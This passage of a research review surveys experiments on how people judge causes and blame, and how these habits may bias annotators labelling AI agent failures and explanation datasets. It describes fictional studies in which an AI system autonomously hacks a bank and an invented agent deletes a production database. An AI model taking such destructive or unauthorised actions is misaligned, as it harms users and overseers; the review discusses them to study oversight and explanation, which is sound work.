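Icard and colleagues used the same kind of story but asked about the factor that broke the norm. They recruited 480 people for each of two experiments, one on prescriptive norms and one on statistical norms. The table gives average ratings from all four experiments.

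| Factor that people rated | Norm that varied | Both needed: norm kept | Both needed: norm broken | Either enough: norm kept | Either enough: norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy (Kominsky and colleagues) | Whether Billy was supposed to come | 4.11 | 2.46 | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Coin flip (Kominsky and colleagues) | Whether the dice result was likely | 5.19 | 2.88 | 4.27 | 4.46 |
| Billy (Icard and colleagues) | Whether Billy broke a rule | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
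| Varied cause (Icard and colleagues) | Whether that cause was unusual | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

In the conjunctive versions, participants rated a factor as more of a cause when it broke a norm, and rated the other factor as less of one. In the disjunctive versions, their rating of the other factor barely changed, and they rated the norm-breaking factor as less of a cause. Icard and colleagues call this reversal "abnormal deflation". Their model predicted it before anyone had looked for it, which is good evidence for the model.

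The reversal makes it harder to correct for the bias, because the direction of the correction depends on how the annotator thinks the factors combine. Even with these very short stories, Icard and colleagues excluded 110 of the 480 participants in the experiment on statistical norms for failing questions about how the factors combined or how likely they were. An annotator working through a long agent log has far more opportunities to misunderstand how the factors combine.

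### When both factors break a norm

Failed agent runs often contain several mistakes, so it matters how people judge causes when more than one factor is abnormal. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,000 adults and five stories. In one story, Sam and Brook each take one of a library's two copies of a new book, and a third reader finds none left. Sam and Brook each either borrow the book properly or, because of unpaid late fees, slip it into a bag.

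On average across the stories, breaking a rule raised the causal rating of the character in Sam's role by 2.30 points when the character in Brook's role had behaved well and by 2.75 when that character had also broken a rule. Brook's bad behavior lowered Sam's rating by 0.88 points if Sam had behaved well but by only 0.43 if Sam had not. Both characters can therefore seem like strong causes when both break a rule.

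This shows that people don't divide a fixed amount of causation between those involved. If they did, any increase in how causal one wrongdoer seemed would be matched by an equal decrease for the other person. Instead, the increase was larger and the decrease smaller when the other person had also broken a rule. A dataset that allows only one cause per failure makes annotators divide causation as if it were limited, which people don't naturally do.

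Gill and colleagues repeated the test with 3,000 adults and norms of proper functioning. In one story, a machine buzzes if a red wire and a black wire both touch its battery. Each wire is supposed either to touch the battery or to be somewhere else. The other story was about an alien's organs. A malfunctioning part gained 0.98 points when the other part was working properly and 1.55 when it wasn't, which matched the pattern for moral rules. The researchers excluded another 2,060 people who had failed an attention check or shared an internet address with another participant.

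The necessity-sufficiency model always predicts this pattern in conjunctive cases. The correlation model that Quillien and Lucas defend predicts it only under certain conditions, for example if people think one of the two permitted actions is less likely than the other. But the correlation model did better in the game with more causes than the outcome needed, so neither model explains all the results.

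Breaking a moral rule seems to have a stronger effect than violating other norms. In Gill and colleagues' stories, moral violations moved ratings by more than 2 points, while malfunctions moved them by 1 to 1.5. In Icard and colleagues' conjunctive stories, a broken rule moved ratings by 2.24 points and an unusual event by 1.00. The stories were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person's wrongdoing has some additional effect.

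### Control

Someone who breaks a rule could usually have followed it, so an effect of rules can easily look like an effect of control. The experiments on norms mostly avoid this problem. Billy and Suzy both chose to log in, and Alex controlled neither the coin nor the dice. Norms changed people's ratings in both cases even though control did not differ, but these experiments don't test whether control has an effect of its own.

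Some evidence comes from stories in which one person's act leads to another's. Kominsky and colleagues summarize earlier studies, including Lagnado and Channon (2008) and McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in which people judged the first person to be less of a cause of the eventual harm when the second person acted voluntarily than when they acted involuntarily. The usual explanation is that a voluntary act breaks the causal chain. If an employee's confusing message leads an administrator to wipe a database on purpose, people should see the message as less of a cause than if it startles the administrator into pressing the wrong key.

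Control might influence causal judgments because people find it easy to imagine a controllable event going differently. Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo studied controllability in this kind of "what if" thinking in 1991. Kominsky and colleagues suggest that a controllable factor could make another factor seem less of a cause, just as a norm violation does, but they did not test this. An earlier study by McGill and Tenbrunsel implies that the effect would depend on how likely the controllable factor was to bring about the outcome. When people could easily imagine one factor being different, they saw the other as less of a cause if the first was likely to bring about the outcome, and more of one if it was unlikely to.

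Control may also affect causal judgments through blame. Kominsky and colleagues describe "excuse validation", the idea that people avoid calling someone a cause if they don't think the person deserves blame. In their example, a car speeds because its accelerator has jammed, and someone dies in the crash. On this account, a lack of control matters because it excuses the person.

One result counts against a general preference for controllable causes. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, describe a story from their earlier work in which Mark is rollerblading on a footpath behind Lauren. A cat jumps out, Lauren steps aside in alarm, and Mark collides with her. People overwhelmingly named the cat as the cause, but when the story added a rule against rollerblading there, they overwhelmingly named Mark. In both versions, Mark could have skated somewhere else and nobody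 could have controlled the cat, so control alone does not explain their answers.

The experiments give fairly strong reasons to think that the broken rules would make the PocketOS agent's confession convincing, and weaker reasons to think that controllability would make it much more convincing.

### Causal thinking, blame, or the word "cause"

Researchers disagree about why broken rules have this effect. Güver and Kneer distinguish four accounts:

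- **Counterfactual.** A violation makes people imagine what would have happened if everyone had followed the norm. The effect is part of how people think about causes, as in the necessity-sufficiency model.
- **Bias.** People want to blame the rule-breaker, so they exaggerate how much that person contributed. Alicke developed the best-known version.
- **Responsibility.** The everyday word "cause" already means something close to "is responsible for". On this view, which Sytsma defends, people who cite the rule-breaker are using the word correctly.
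- **Pragmatic.** "Cause" is ambiguous, and people sometimes take a question about causes to be asking who is accountable. Samland and Waldmann defend this view.

In an early experiment by Alicke, a driver speeding home to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine has an accident. People considered the driver with the cocaine more of a cause of the accident. It is hard to tell whether this judgment is biased. Neither object has anything to do with the collision, but Sytsma found that people also assume the driver with the cocaine is worse at driving, which may have given them a relevant reason for their answer.

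Güver and Kneer therefore included rules that couldn't reasonably matter. In their first story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches colored powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. It catches fire from Mark's cigarette and injures several people. Depending on the version, Mark has broken no rule, has broken a smoking ban or a dress code, or has ignored a request that everyone wear a green cap so that the festival can break a world record. In a second story, sparks from a construction site set fire to Mark's trash bags and then to the building. Depending on the version, the rules forbid leaving things by the entrance, or require people to use blue bags instead of gray ones or to tie their bags with a sailor's knot.

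Some participants read one version. Others read two side by side, one without a rule and one in which the main character broke a rule. The table shows how much breaking each rule raised causal ratings, as a multiple of the typical spread in people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Broken rule | Festival, one version | Festival, side by side | Trash bags, one version | Trash bags, side by side |
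|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Sensible but unrelated | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | about 0 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

People who saw one version thought that Mark had done more to cause the injuries if he wasn't wearing a green cap. Most people who could compare two versions rated both the same. People don't seem to endorse the influence of silly rules once they notice it, though they may also have guessed what the researchers were testing and tried to look consistent. The effect of relevant rules also shrank but remained substantial, so many people apparently think that a ban on smoking bears on what caused a fire.

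These results are hard to explain with the counterfactual account, because wearing the cap would not have prevented the fire. A defender could explain the festival result by saying that people imagine the organizers enforcing the rule and turning Mark away at the gate. That reply doesn't explain the trash bag result, because a blue bag in the same place would have burned just as well.

Güver and Kneer also checked whether the silly rules made the accident seem more foreseeable, which would have given people a legitimate reason to hold Mark responsible. In an experiment with 960 people, some judged foreseeability before they learned about the fire. The silly rule did not significantly change their foreseeability ratings, but it still raised their causal ratings by 0.77. People who already knew about the fire did find the accident slightly more foreseeable if Mark had tied the wrong knot. A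 similar experiment with 680 people, using a shooting-range scenario, gave the same pattern. Annotators of failed runs and incident investigators always know the outcome, like the people who had already learned about the fire.

In the first two stories, blame ratings could account statistically for the whole effect of rules on causal ratings. The bias account predicts this, but people gave both ratings in the same session, and the data fit the reverse explanation almost as well, that judging someone to be the cause leads people to blame them.

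The bias account has trouble with other findings besides abnormal deflation. The effect also appears with a coin, a wire and an alien's organ, which nobody wants to blame. Gill and colleagues also cite work by Henne and colleagues in which the effect appeared in judgments about outcomes that hadn't happened yet. There was no harm to blame anyone for, although people might have been anticipating it.

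Gerstenberg and Icard tested causal judgments in a scenario with no people or rules. *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, describes the animations, in which two balls roll toward a third through barriers. One barrier lets a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Participants learned these odds from ten clips, then watched one in which both balls got through and the third ball went through a gate. If the third ball needed both hits, participants said it went through the gate because of the ball that was usually blocked. If either hit was enough, they cited the ball that usually got through. The reversal appeared even though a moral reading of "cause" makes little sense here.

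The pragmatic account also has supporting evidence. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* reports that norms no longer influenced causal judgments when participants learned about the causes trial by trial instead of reading a story. The paper attributes this to the task drawing attention to the mechanism, so that people stop answering a question about accountability. Danks et al. likewise report that moral considerations did not influence some types of causal thinking. In the ball experiment, people also learned through repeated observation, but rarity still affected their judgments. Rules may therefore lose their influence when people learn from observation, while frequencies keep theirs, but no experiment discussed here compared the two directly.

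At least two processes probably shape causal ratings. One responds to how unusual a factor is and how it combines with others, and it applies to dice and balls as well as to people. The other raises the ratings of people who have done wrong, and depends on blame, on how participants understand the question, or on both. Icard and colleagues allow for this possibility. Two processes would explain why moral rules seem to have larger effects than malfunctions, and why silly rules have any effect.

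Knowledge of the rule complicates every account. Güver and Kneer report research by Kirfel and Phillips in which people did not consider someone more of a cause for breaking a rule unknowingly. *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge* (2016) examined the influence of mental states and blame in five-year-olds and adults. Gill and colleagues cite it as showing that even children of that age tend to favor the rule-breaker as the cause. An AI system that writes that it knew the rules and ignored them supplies the detail that seems to make people consider a human rule-breaker more of a cause.

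### What people infer from an explanation

Harding and colleagues' communication model predicts that listeners can infer what is normal from the cause a speaker cites. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school and is good at only one of them. If Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy, most listeners would guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

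Kirfel and colleagues ran two experiments on what people infer from an explanation. Participants could infer whether the cited cause was normal when they knew how the causes combined, and could infer how the causes combined when they knew which cause was normal. Both results held for statistical and prescriptive norms.

The inference about structure could mislead an overseer in the database case. Suppose the overseer knows that write permission is common and ambiguous instructions are rare, and reads that the agent deleted the database because it had write permission. People normally cite the common factor when either factor is enough, so the overseer might wrongly conclude from this true explanation that permission was sufficient by itself and that the agent would have deleted the database even with a clear instruction. Naming the ambiguous instruction instead makes this mistake less likely,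 which is one reason for a well-informed explainer to follow people's habits.

Most experiments tell participants everything that happened, whereas someone investigating a model's behavior usually has to infer some of it. Droop, Quillien and Bramley, in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, studied how 284 people infer what happened and select an explanation when they have to do both. In one story, a contestant on a cookery show passes by completing a main course or a dessert that the judge also likes. Participants saw which dishes the contestant had completed but not what the judge thought, then picked one event to explain the result.

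People chose an event they had not observed 61.2% of the time. This percentage alone doesn't show a preference for unobserved events, because four of the six answers consistent with the story were about them. But Droop and colleagues built a model that inferred the hidden events and then ranked the causes by correlation, and people's odds of choosing an unobserved event were about 1.5 times the model's. When choosing between two observed events, people still tended to pick the rarer one. Surprisingly, the model predicted answers better without its causal-selection component, because that component gave too much weight to observed events.

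Droop and colleagues speculate that people cite the causes they have inferred because this saves the listener the effort. If annotators do the same, they may prefer "the agent misunderstood the request" to "the agent had write permission", even though the logs record the permission and the misunderstanding is a guess. Their labels would then name the cause with weaker evidence. This extrapolates from stories about cooking, reading groups and job interviews.

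### What would carry over to annotators

Annotators of AI failures do roughly what the participants in these experiments did, but with longer records, more expertise and written guidelines. How much of the experimental pattern appears in their labels depends on which account of the effect is right.

If the counterfactual account is right, almost all of these findings should carry over to explanations of AI behavior. Annotators would favor rare or forbidden factors when they thought several were necessary, and common or permitted ones when they thought one was enough. They would do this even when there is nobody to blame, such as when they highlight the words in a text that led a model to its answer. Telling them to set blame aside would not help much, but giving them accurate information about frequencies and how the factors combine would change what they choose.

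The bias account implies a narrower problem. Highlighted words should be mostly free of the bias, but labels that single out one agent in a team could be affected if annotators are willing to blame software. An agent that ignored an unimportant formatting rule early in a run might be blamed for an unrelated failure later. Annotators should make this mistake less often if they can compare the run with a matching one in which the agent followed the rule.

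Zhang and colleagues asked the experts who labeled Who&When to name the agent "directly responsible" for each failure. On the responsibility account, the experts may have answered that question well, and the error would be to treat their answers as evidence of which correction would have made the run succeed. On this account, the labels should also depend on what the experts believed an agent knew or could have foreseen, but not on irrelevant rules.

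The pragmatic account is the easiest to test. Researchers could give two groups of annotators the same logs, ask one group what caused the failure, and ask the other whether the run would have succeeded if a particular step had been different. If the account is right, broken rules should affect only the first group's answers. If the ball experiment is a better guide, clearer wording would weaken the influence of rules, but annotators would still favor unusual events.

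## Experiments in which an AI system is one of the causes

Unlike the people, wires and dice in those stories, an AI system can look like either a person making a choice or a part that failed. In a smaller group of experiments, people judge an AI that is one of the causes. The most detailed is Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a set of five studies built on one fictional crime.

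In each version, a man named Henry Brown exchanges messages with a widely used AI system, and one of the two then hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants from the UK and the US rated each party's causation, blame and foreseeability from 0 to 100. On the same scale, they rated how likely the losses would have been without that party, a rough version of the but-for test. They scored each party separately, so they could raise one party's rating without lowering the other's.

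### Who chose the crime and who carried it out

In Study 1, 50 people read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. They gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. The blame ratings were close to the causal ratings, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. The bias account of norm effects can apply to AI agents only if people are willing to blame software, and these participants were quite willing to do so.

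Part of the gap reflects that participants saw the AI as more necessary for the losses than Brown was. They put the likelihood of the losses at 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without Brown. But the AI also broke a norm, chose the method and acted last, and any of these could have raised its rating. When participants explained their ratings, 26% of the responses mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm. These explanations are weak evidence of what influenced the ratings, since people don't always know why they judge as they do.

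Study 2 varied who set the goal and who chose the means, with a little over 50 people reading each version. When Brown explicitly told the AI to make money by infiltrating the bank's accounts, the causal ratings reversed, to 82 for Brown and 62.2 for the AI. Participants rated Brown about 20 points higher as a cause even though they saw the two contributions as about equally necessary, judging the losses almost equally unlikely without Brown (24.0) and without the AI (21.8).

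Study 3 swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table shows the causal ratings from the first three studies and the three factors that could explain them.

| Story | Broke a norm | Chose hacking | Did the hacking | AI | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money (Study 1) | AI | AI | AI | 80.4 | 42.2 |
| Brown asks for money for a political campaign (Study 2) | AI | AI | AI | 79.5 | 50.9 |
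| Brown only mentions his campaign, and the AI sets the goal too (Study 2) | AI | AI | AI | 78.1 | 48.0 |
| Brown orders the AI to hack (Study 2) | Both | Brown | AI | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| AI orders Brown to hack (Study 3) | Both | AI | Brown | 56.3 | 84.4 |
| AI asks Brown for money (Study 3) | Brown | Brown | Brown | 27.4 | 92.7 |

In four of the six stories, all three factors point to the same party, so the ratings can't show which factor mattered. In the other two, one party explicitly orders the other to commit the crime, and people rate Brown higher than the AI both times. When Brown gives the order, the AI is closer to the outcome, so his higher rating suggests that choosing the crime matters more than committing it. But people also rate him higher when he only carries out the AI's order, so neither choice nor closeness explains both results.

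Carro and Lagnado suggest that the missing factor is autonomy. A person ordered to rob a bank can refuse, while an AI given the same order may seem to have little freedom to do anything else. This would be an effect of controllability, and it fits both stories. It is still a guess, because nobody asked participants how much control they thought each party had. People may instead simply see the human as more of a cause whenever a human and an AI have both done wrong. The AI's rating also stayed at about 78 when it had more autonomy and set its own goal as well as the means.

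If the pattern holds for real failures, "the user told it to" should be an especially convincing explanation of misuse. That explanation may be correct, but it leaves out that the model obeyed. This matters to a safety team because the model would also have prevented the losses by refusing.

### Adding a developer and dividing the system

Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In the version with an explicit order, the company had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. The average causal ratings were 85.7 for Brown, 77.9 for the developer and 54.3 for the AI. In the version with a vague request, the company had not tested the system properly. The average ratings were then 81.8 for the developer, 73.3 for the AI and 38.1 for Brown, and the difference between the developer and the AI was not statistically significant.

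The developer's high ratings are evidence against closeness as the explanation, because the developer acted long before the hacking and never chose it. Norm violation could explain the ratings, since releasing a dangerous or poorly tested system breaks a professional standard. So could a belief that developers control what their systems do. But breaking a norm did not always make someone look like a major cause. In the version with the vague request, Brown left the AI unattended while he went grocery shopping, although the developer said that users were expected to supervise it closely. Participants may have discounted that rule because it came from a company with an interest in blaming him.

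Carro and Lagnado conclude that mentioning the developer reduced the causal role people gave to the user, Brown, but not the one they gave to the AI. They compare Brown's rating of 38.1 in Study 4, which mentioned the developer, with his 50.9 in Study 2. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brown wanted the money for a political campaign in Study 2 and had no such motive in Study 4. In Study 1, which mentioned neither the campaign nor the developer, his rating was 42.2. The four-point difference between Studies 1 and 4 could easily be due to chance, since the ratings came from separate groups of people.

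Study 5 left the developer out and described the AI as two components. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. In the version with a vague request, the tool got a causal rating of 78.4, the language model 68.7 and Brown 25.0. The tool's higher rating than the language model's is consistent with people favoring causes closer to the outcome. However, participants also read that the tool had acted "autonomously", which may have raised its rating.

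Dividing the system did little to reduce the AI's apparent role. The paper reports a fall from 79.5 to 68.7, but the lower figure is for the language model alone, and the tool scored almost as high as the undivided AI had. Brown's rating, however, was 17 points lower than even the 42.2 from Study 1, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. His request didn't seem any less necessary. Participants put the likelihood of the losses without him at 31.4, slightly below the 38.3 in Study 1. When Brown had explicitly ordered the hacking, dividing the system made little difference to any agent's rating.

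Readers would therefore probably be less willing to accept an explanation that cites a vague request if they had just learned that the AI consists of a model and a tool, even though the incident was the same. This could be a practical problem, because there is no single correct way to divide an AI agent into parts. One team might describe the agent that deleted the database in the invented example as a single system, while another might list a model, a memory, a command runner and a permission service. These results suggest that the second team would be less likely to accept the employee's ambiguous instruction as the cause.

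The tool's higher rating could mislead overseers in another way. In many real agents, the part that executes commands is ordinary software that runs whatever the model sends it. If overseers favor the component nearest to the damage, they may accept this software as the explanation even though the decision came from the model.

### The same mistake by a human and a machine

Researchers disagree about whether people generally see an AI as more of a cause than a human. In Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people in one study and 317 in another read about driving mistakes that led to crashes. They rated automated vehicles as more of a cause, and more to blame, than human drivers who made the same mistakes. Surprise doesn't seem to explain the difference, because participants in the second study thought machines were somewhat more likely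 than humans to make mistakes.

A study of cars with two drivers had a different result. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, people rated the blame and causal responsibility of a main driver and a backup driver for fatal crashes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people rated that driver higher, and it made little difference whether it was a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people rated the machine lower. A machine that was driving averaged 68 if its backup was also a machine and 57.2 if its backup was a human, though it made the same mistake in both cases. These figures combine the ratings of blame and causal responsibility, which did not differ significantly according to an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*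 (2018).

This matters for incidents in which an AI agent acts badly and a person has also configured something badly. Convincing people that the person's contribution was an error, rather than an ordinary setting, may also make the AI look like less of a cause. The bank story with an explicit order fits this pattern, since both parties did wrong and people rated the human higher.

Other studies found no general difference in how people judge humans and machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Blame depended on which party had broken a norm, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, asked 298 people about a patient who harmed herself after talking to either a human or an AI therapist. People gave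 the two therapists similar causal ratings for the same behavior. But when the therapist was cold or followed a script, people rated the human therapist as more of a cause than the supervisor, while they rated the AI therapist and its developer about equally. As in the bank story, people seem readier to treat a company as a cause when an AI it made acted than when an employee did.

Ratings also depend on how human the AI seems. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. How an AI is described also affects judgments of responsibility when no harm is involved. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants gave an AI more responsibility for an artwork when the text described the AI as an artist than when it described the AI as an artist's tool.

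The direction of the bias seems to depend on whether a human also made a mistake and on how the writer describes the system, so these experiments don't support a fixed correction for human labels, such as marking down every explanation that names the AI.

### From rating the parties to accepting explanations

Almost all of these studies asked members of the public about fictional events, usually harmful ones. Engineers may judge differently because they know more about how agents work and have a system to repair. The stories also state facts that an overseer would have to find out. In the bank story with the vague request, participants read that investigators had established the facts and that the AI "took the initiative". Someone reviewing a real log must decide whether the agent took any initiative. A summary that contains that phrase could influence the verdict, but the events and the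 wording changed together across the stories, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from each.

The ratings also apply to whole parties, such as the AI, while explanations usually cite something more specific. Someone who rates the AI at 80 might accept that a phrase in the prompt misled it, that its training rewarded reckless shortcuts, or that it wanted money. These explanations call for different repairs, and the ratings don't show which explanation people would prefer.

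Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, came closer to testing explanations, because their participants wrote and rated them. The researchers made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In the first study, 54 people each watched seven animations and responded to four prompts about each:

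- describe what the car did
- explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal
- explain how the situation influenced it
- describe changes to the situation that would make it act differently

Half of the writers learned that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only about a "car". In the second study, 382 other people rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. Each person saw one animation and 13 explanations of it. They rated how much each explanation was about the car's goals, other road users, or the road and traffic laws, and how satisfying, complete and detailed it was.

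People often mentioned purposes without being asked to. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained wording such as "in order to" or "waited to". The count is rough because the list of phrases included "have to" and "need to", which can express a constraint as easily as a goal. It is also hard to count how often people preferred purposes to mechanisms, because they tended to combine the two. Raters judged that 719 of the 986 other explanations (73%) mixed at least two types. In a typical mixture, a person might say that the car saw the crossing and stopped to let people cross.

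The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, the better people rated it. This predicted perceived quality better than any other feature the researchers measured, including references to the road or other road users. It was also the best predictor of whether an explanation seemed to help people judge when to trust the car. But asking for purposes did not produce better explanations than asking about influences, and both prompts did only slightly better than the one about changes to the situation. This last comparison may be a little unfair, since that prompt asked for a different course of events rather than an explanation of the one people had watched.

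Ratings were about the same whether the writer had been thinking of a self-driving car or an ordinary one. Gyevnar and colleagues take this as a sign that people readily describe machines as having goals and beliefs. The similar ratings don't show that readers hold humans and machines to the same standard, because the questions to raters always referred to a self-driving car.

For AI oversight, the larger limitation is that the cars were animations, and no driving model had produced their behavior. The study therefore measured the explanations' plausibility but could not measure their faithfulness. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that people might prefer different explanations if they knew more about the system driving the cars.

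### What purposes leave out

An explanation that cites an AI system's purpose can easily omit causes such as training data and prompt wording. For example, saying that an agent deleted a database "to clear an error" doesn't explain why the agent treated deletion as a reasonable fix, which could be due to examples in its training data, a line in its instructions, or both. The explanation still sounds complete because it makes the action understandable in the way that a colleague's action would be, and overseers who find it satisfying have less reason to ask about the other causes. Gyevnar and colleagues raise a related concern, that a company could describe an accident in terms of what the car wanted and so draw attention away from the people who designed it.

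Purposes can still be good explanations. Someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed, so knowing the intention helps predict what the person will do in new circumstances. If an AI agent behaves the same way, an overseer may learn more from its goal than from the wording of one prompt.

Researchers could change the circumstances to test whether the agent deleted the database in order to clear the error. If it did, it should look for another way to clear the error when deletion is impossible, and it should still try to delete the database when the instruction is reworded but keeps its meaning. If a small change of wording stops the deletion, the wording made the difference. Explaining the deletion by its purpose would then lead overseers to expect deletions in runs where none would happen.

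A preference for explanations that cite purposes probably would not make overseers more likely to notice a constant disposition, such as an agent's tendency to delete things whenever it gets stuck. The purposes people gave for the blue car mostly concerned the immediate situation, such as letting pedestrians cross, rather than lasting tendencies.

Asking people how an outcome could have been avoided would bring in more causes, but it also biases their answers. Gyevnar and colleagues cite research by Mandel and Lehman showing that people who explain what caused a crash tend to name something that usually goes with crashes, such as a drunk driver, while people who imagine how it could have been avoided focus on things that someone could have controlled, such as the victim's route home. An overseer who asks how a deletion could have been avoided may therefore hear about the employee's instruction,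 which was easy to change, and very little about the training data, which nobody at the company could have changed.

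## Datasets that treat human labels as the correct explanation

The people in those experiments gave their ratings for a single study. Annotators who label a dataset can have a more lasting influence, because researchers treat their labels as correct and may score new explanation methods against them for years. If causal selection shapes the labels, a method can score well by matching the annotators' preferences, even if it describes the model badly.

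### How annotators' choices become an answer key

Most of these datasets are for text classification, where a model gives each text a label, such as "positive" for a film review. Annotators give a rationale for each label, mostly by marking words in the text. Researchers usually combine several annotators' rationales by keeping the words that a majority marked, and they treat those words as the ground truth.

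An explanation method then scores according to how far its chosen words overlap with the key. Suppose the key for "a slow but beautiful and moving film" consists of "beautiful" and "moving", and a method picks "slow", "beautiful" and "moving". Its precision, the share of its words that are in the key, is 2/3. Its recall, the share of the key that it found, is 1. Token F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

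This gives 0.8. Another measure, intersection over union (IOU), divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either, which gives 2/3 here. A third measure, for methods that give every word an importance score, checks whether the words in the key rank above the rest.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined these measures with seven datasets in a common format, covering tasks from film reviews to reports of clinical trials. It counted an explanation as a match if its IOU with a human rationale was above 0.5. Agreement between annotators in six of the datasets ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly high, although the top figure came from only 24 documents.

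DeYoung and colleagues warned that overlap between a model's rationale and the words people marked does not show that the model relied on those words. They used overlap to measure plausibility and proposed separate tests of faithfulness.

The instructions to annotators also limit what the answer key can contain. In e-SNLI, one of the seven datasets, annotators explain whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. For contradictions, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence, but for "neither" they could mark words only in the second. If a model labels a pair "neither" because of a word in the first sentence, an explanation that names that word loses points, no matter how much the word affected the model's answer.

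Merging annotators' votes removes more candidate explanations. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts, each labeled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. Agreement on the rationales was only 0.49, on a similar scale from chance to perfect. In one post attacking people who support immigration, all three marked "immigration" and "islamic", but only one marked "idiot", so a majority vote drops the plainest insult in the post. The annotator who marked it had labeled the post offensive, while the other two had labeled it hate speech, so they were partly giving reasons for different conclusions.

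Researchers still score explanations against human rationales. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents software that does this for eight explanation methods. *X-MuTeST* (2026) uses token F1 and IOU for hate speech in several languages, and *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) uses token F1 for tweets about humanitarian crises. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that the words HateXplain's annotators marked "could serve as the ground-truth explanations".

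The practice has also spread to self-explanations. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four language models to pick out the words behind their own answers and compared these with human rationales. They consider human rationales "the ground truth for explaining a decision". For one set of film reviews, they kept a rationale only if its annotator had chosen the correct label, and for another, the annotators received the correct label in advance. In two of the three tasks, they asked a model to explain itself only when its answer was right. These choices make the comparison cleaner, but they exclude some mistakes, and an overseer usually wants an explanation because something went wrong.

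Some explanation methods are designed to agree with people. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a method that searches for words the model treats as evidence for a label. It favors connected stretches of text because people find isolated words hard to accept as an explanation. The goal is for explanations to be faithful to the model and to match human rationales. They can do both when the model and the reader rely on the same phrases, but if a single odd word determined the model's prediction, the preference for connected text may hide it.

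### Scoring a complete explanation against a one-cause key

If an answer key lists only one cause, an explanation can lose points for being complete. The made-up figures below show how this can happen in the invented database case.

The ambiguous instruction and the write permission were both necessary for the deletion, and their strengths under the necessity-sufficiency formula were 0.99 and 0.19, respectively. If each annotator names one cause, with probability proportional to its strength, about 84% (0.99/1.18) will name the instruction, so the majority label will be "instruction" alone. Researchers who reran the agent, changing one factor at a time, would find both causes. The table shows the F1 scores of three explanations against each of these two answer keys.

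| Causes the explanation names | F1 against the annotators' key | F1 against the intervention key |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and permission | 0.67 | 1 |
| Instruction only | 1 | 0.67 |
| Permission only | 0 | 0.67 |

The complete explanation scores lower than the partial one under the annotators' key but higher under the intervention key. The explanation that names only the permission scores lowest under the annotators' key, although it is as true as the one they prefer. Scoring by IOU can penalize the complete explanation even more. It shares one cause out of two with the annotators' key, so its IOU is exactly 0.5 and it would not count as a match under the ERASER rule.

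Adding annotators would not help, because a panel of three would choose the instruction about 93% of the time, and a larger panel would choose it more often still. Any two annotators would agree 73% of the time, so the labels might look reasonably reliable. Researchers could instead keep every cause that at least one person named, but only about 41% of three-person panels would then produce a key with both causes. They could also keep the proportions, as Muscato and colleagues do by grading each word's importance instead of marking it yes or no. The permission would then stay in the key at 16%, still far below the instruction.

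The illustration assumes that people choose causes in proportion to their causal strength, but the formulas predict only which cause people will rank higher. It also assumes that each annotator has to pick one cause. The experts who labeled Who&When, a dataset of failed agent runs, did have to pick one, but annotators who mark words in a text can usually mark as many as they like. Causal selection should therefore distort answer keys limited to a single cause more than it distorts highlighted text.

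### How human rationales perform when researchers test them on models

If human rationales are the correct explanations of a model's decisions, then the marked words should matter to the model. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this on six datasets, four of them from ERASER. They used two tests that researchers normally apply to explanations from machines. Sufficiency asks whether the model reaches the same answer when it sees only the rationale, and comprehensiveness asks how much its confidence falls when it sees everything else:

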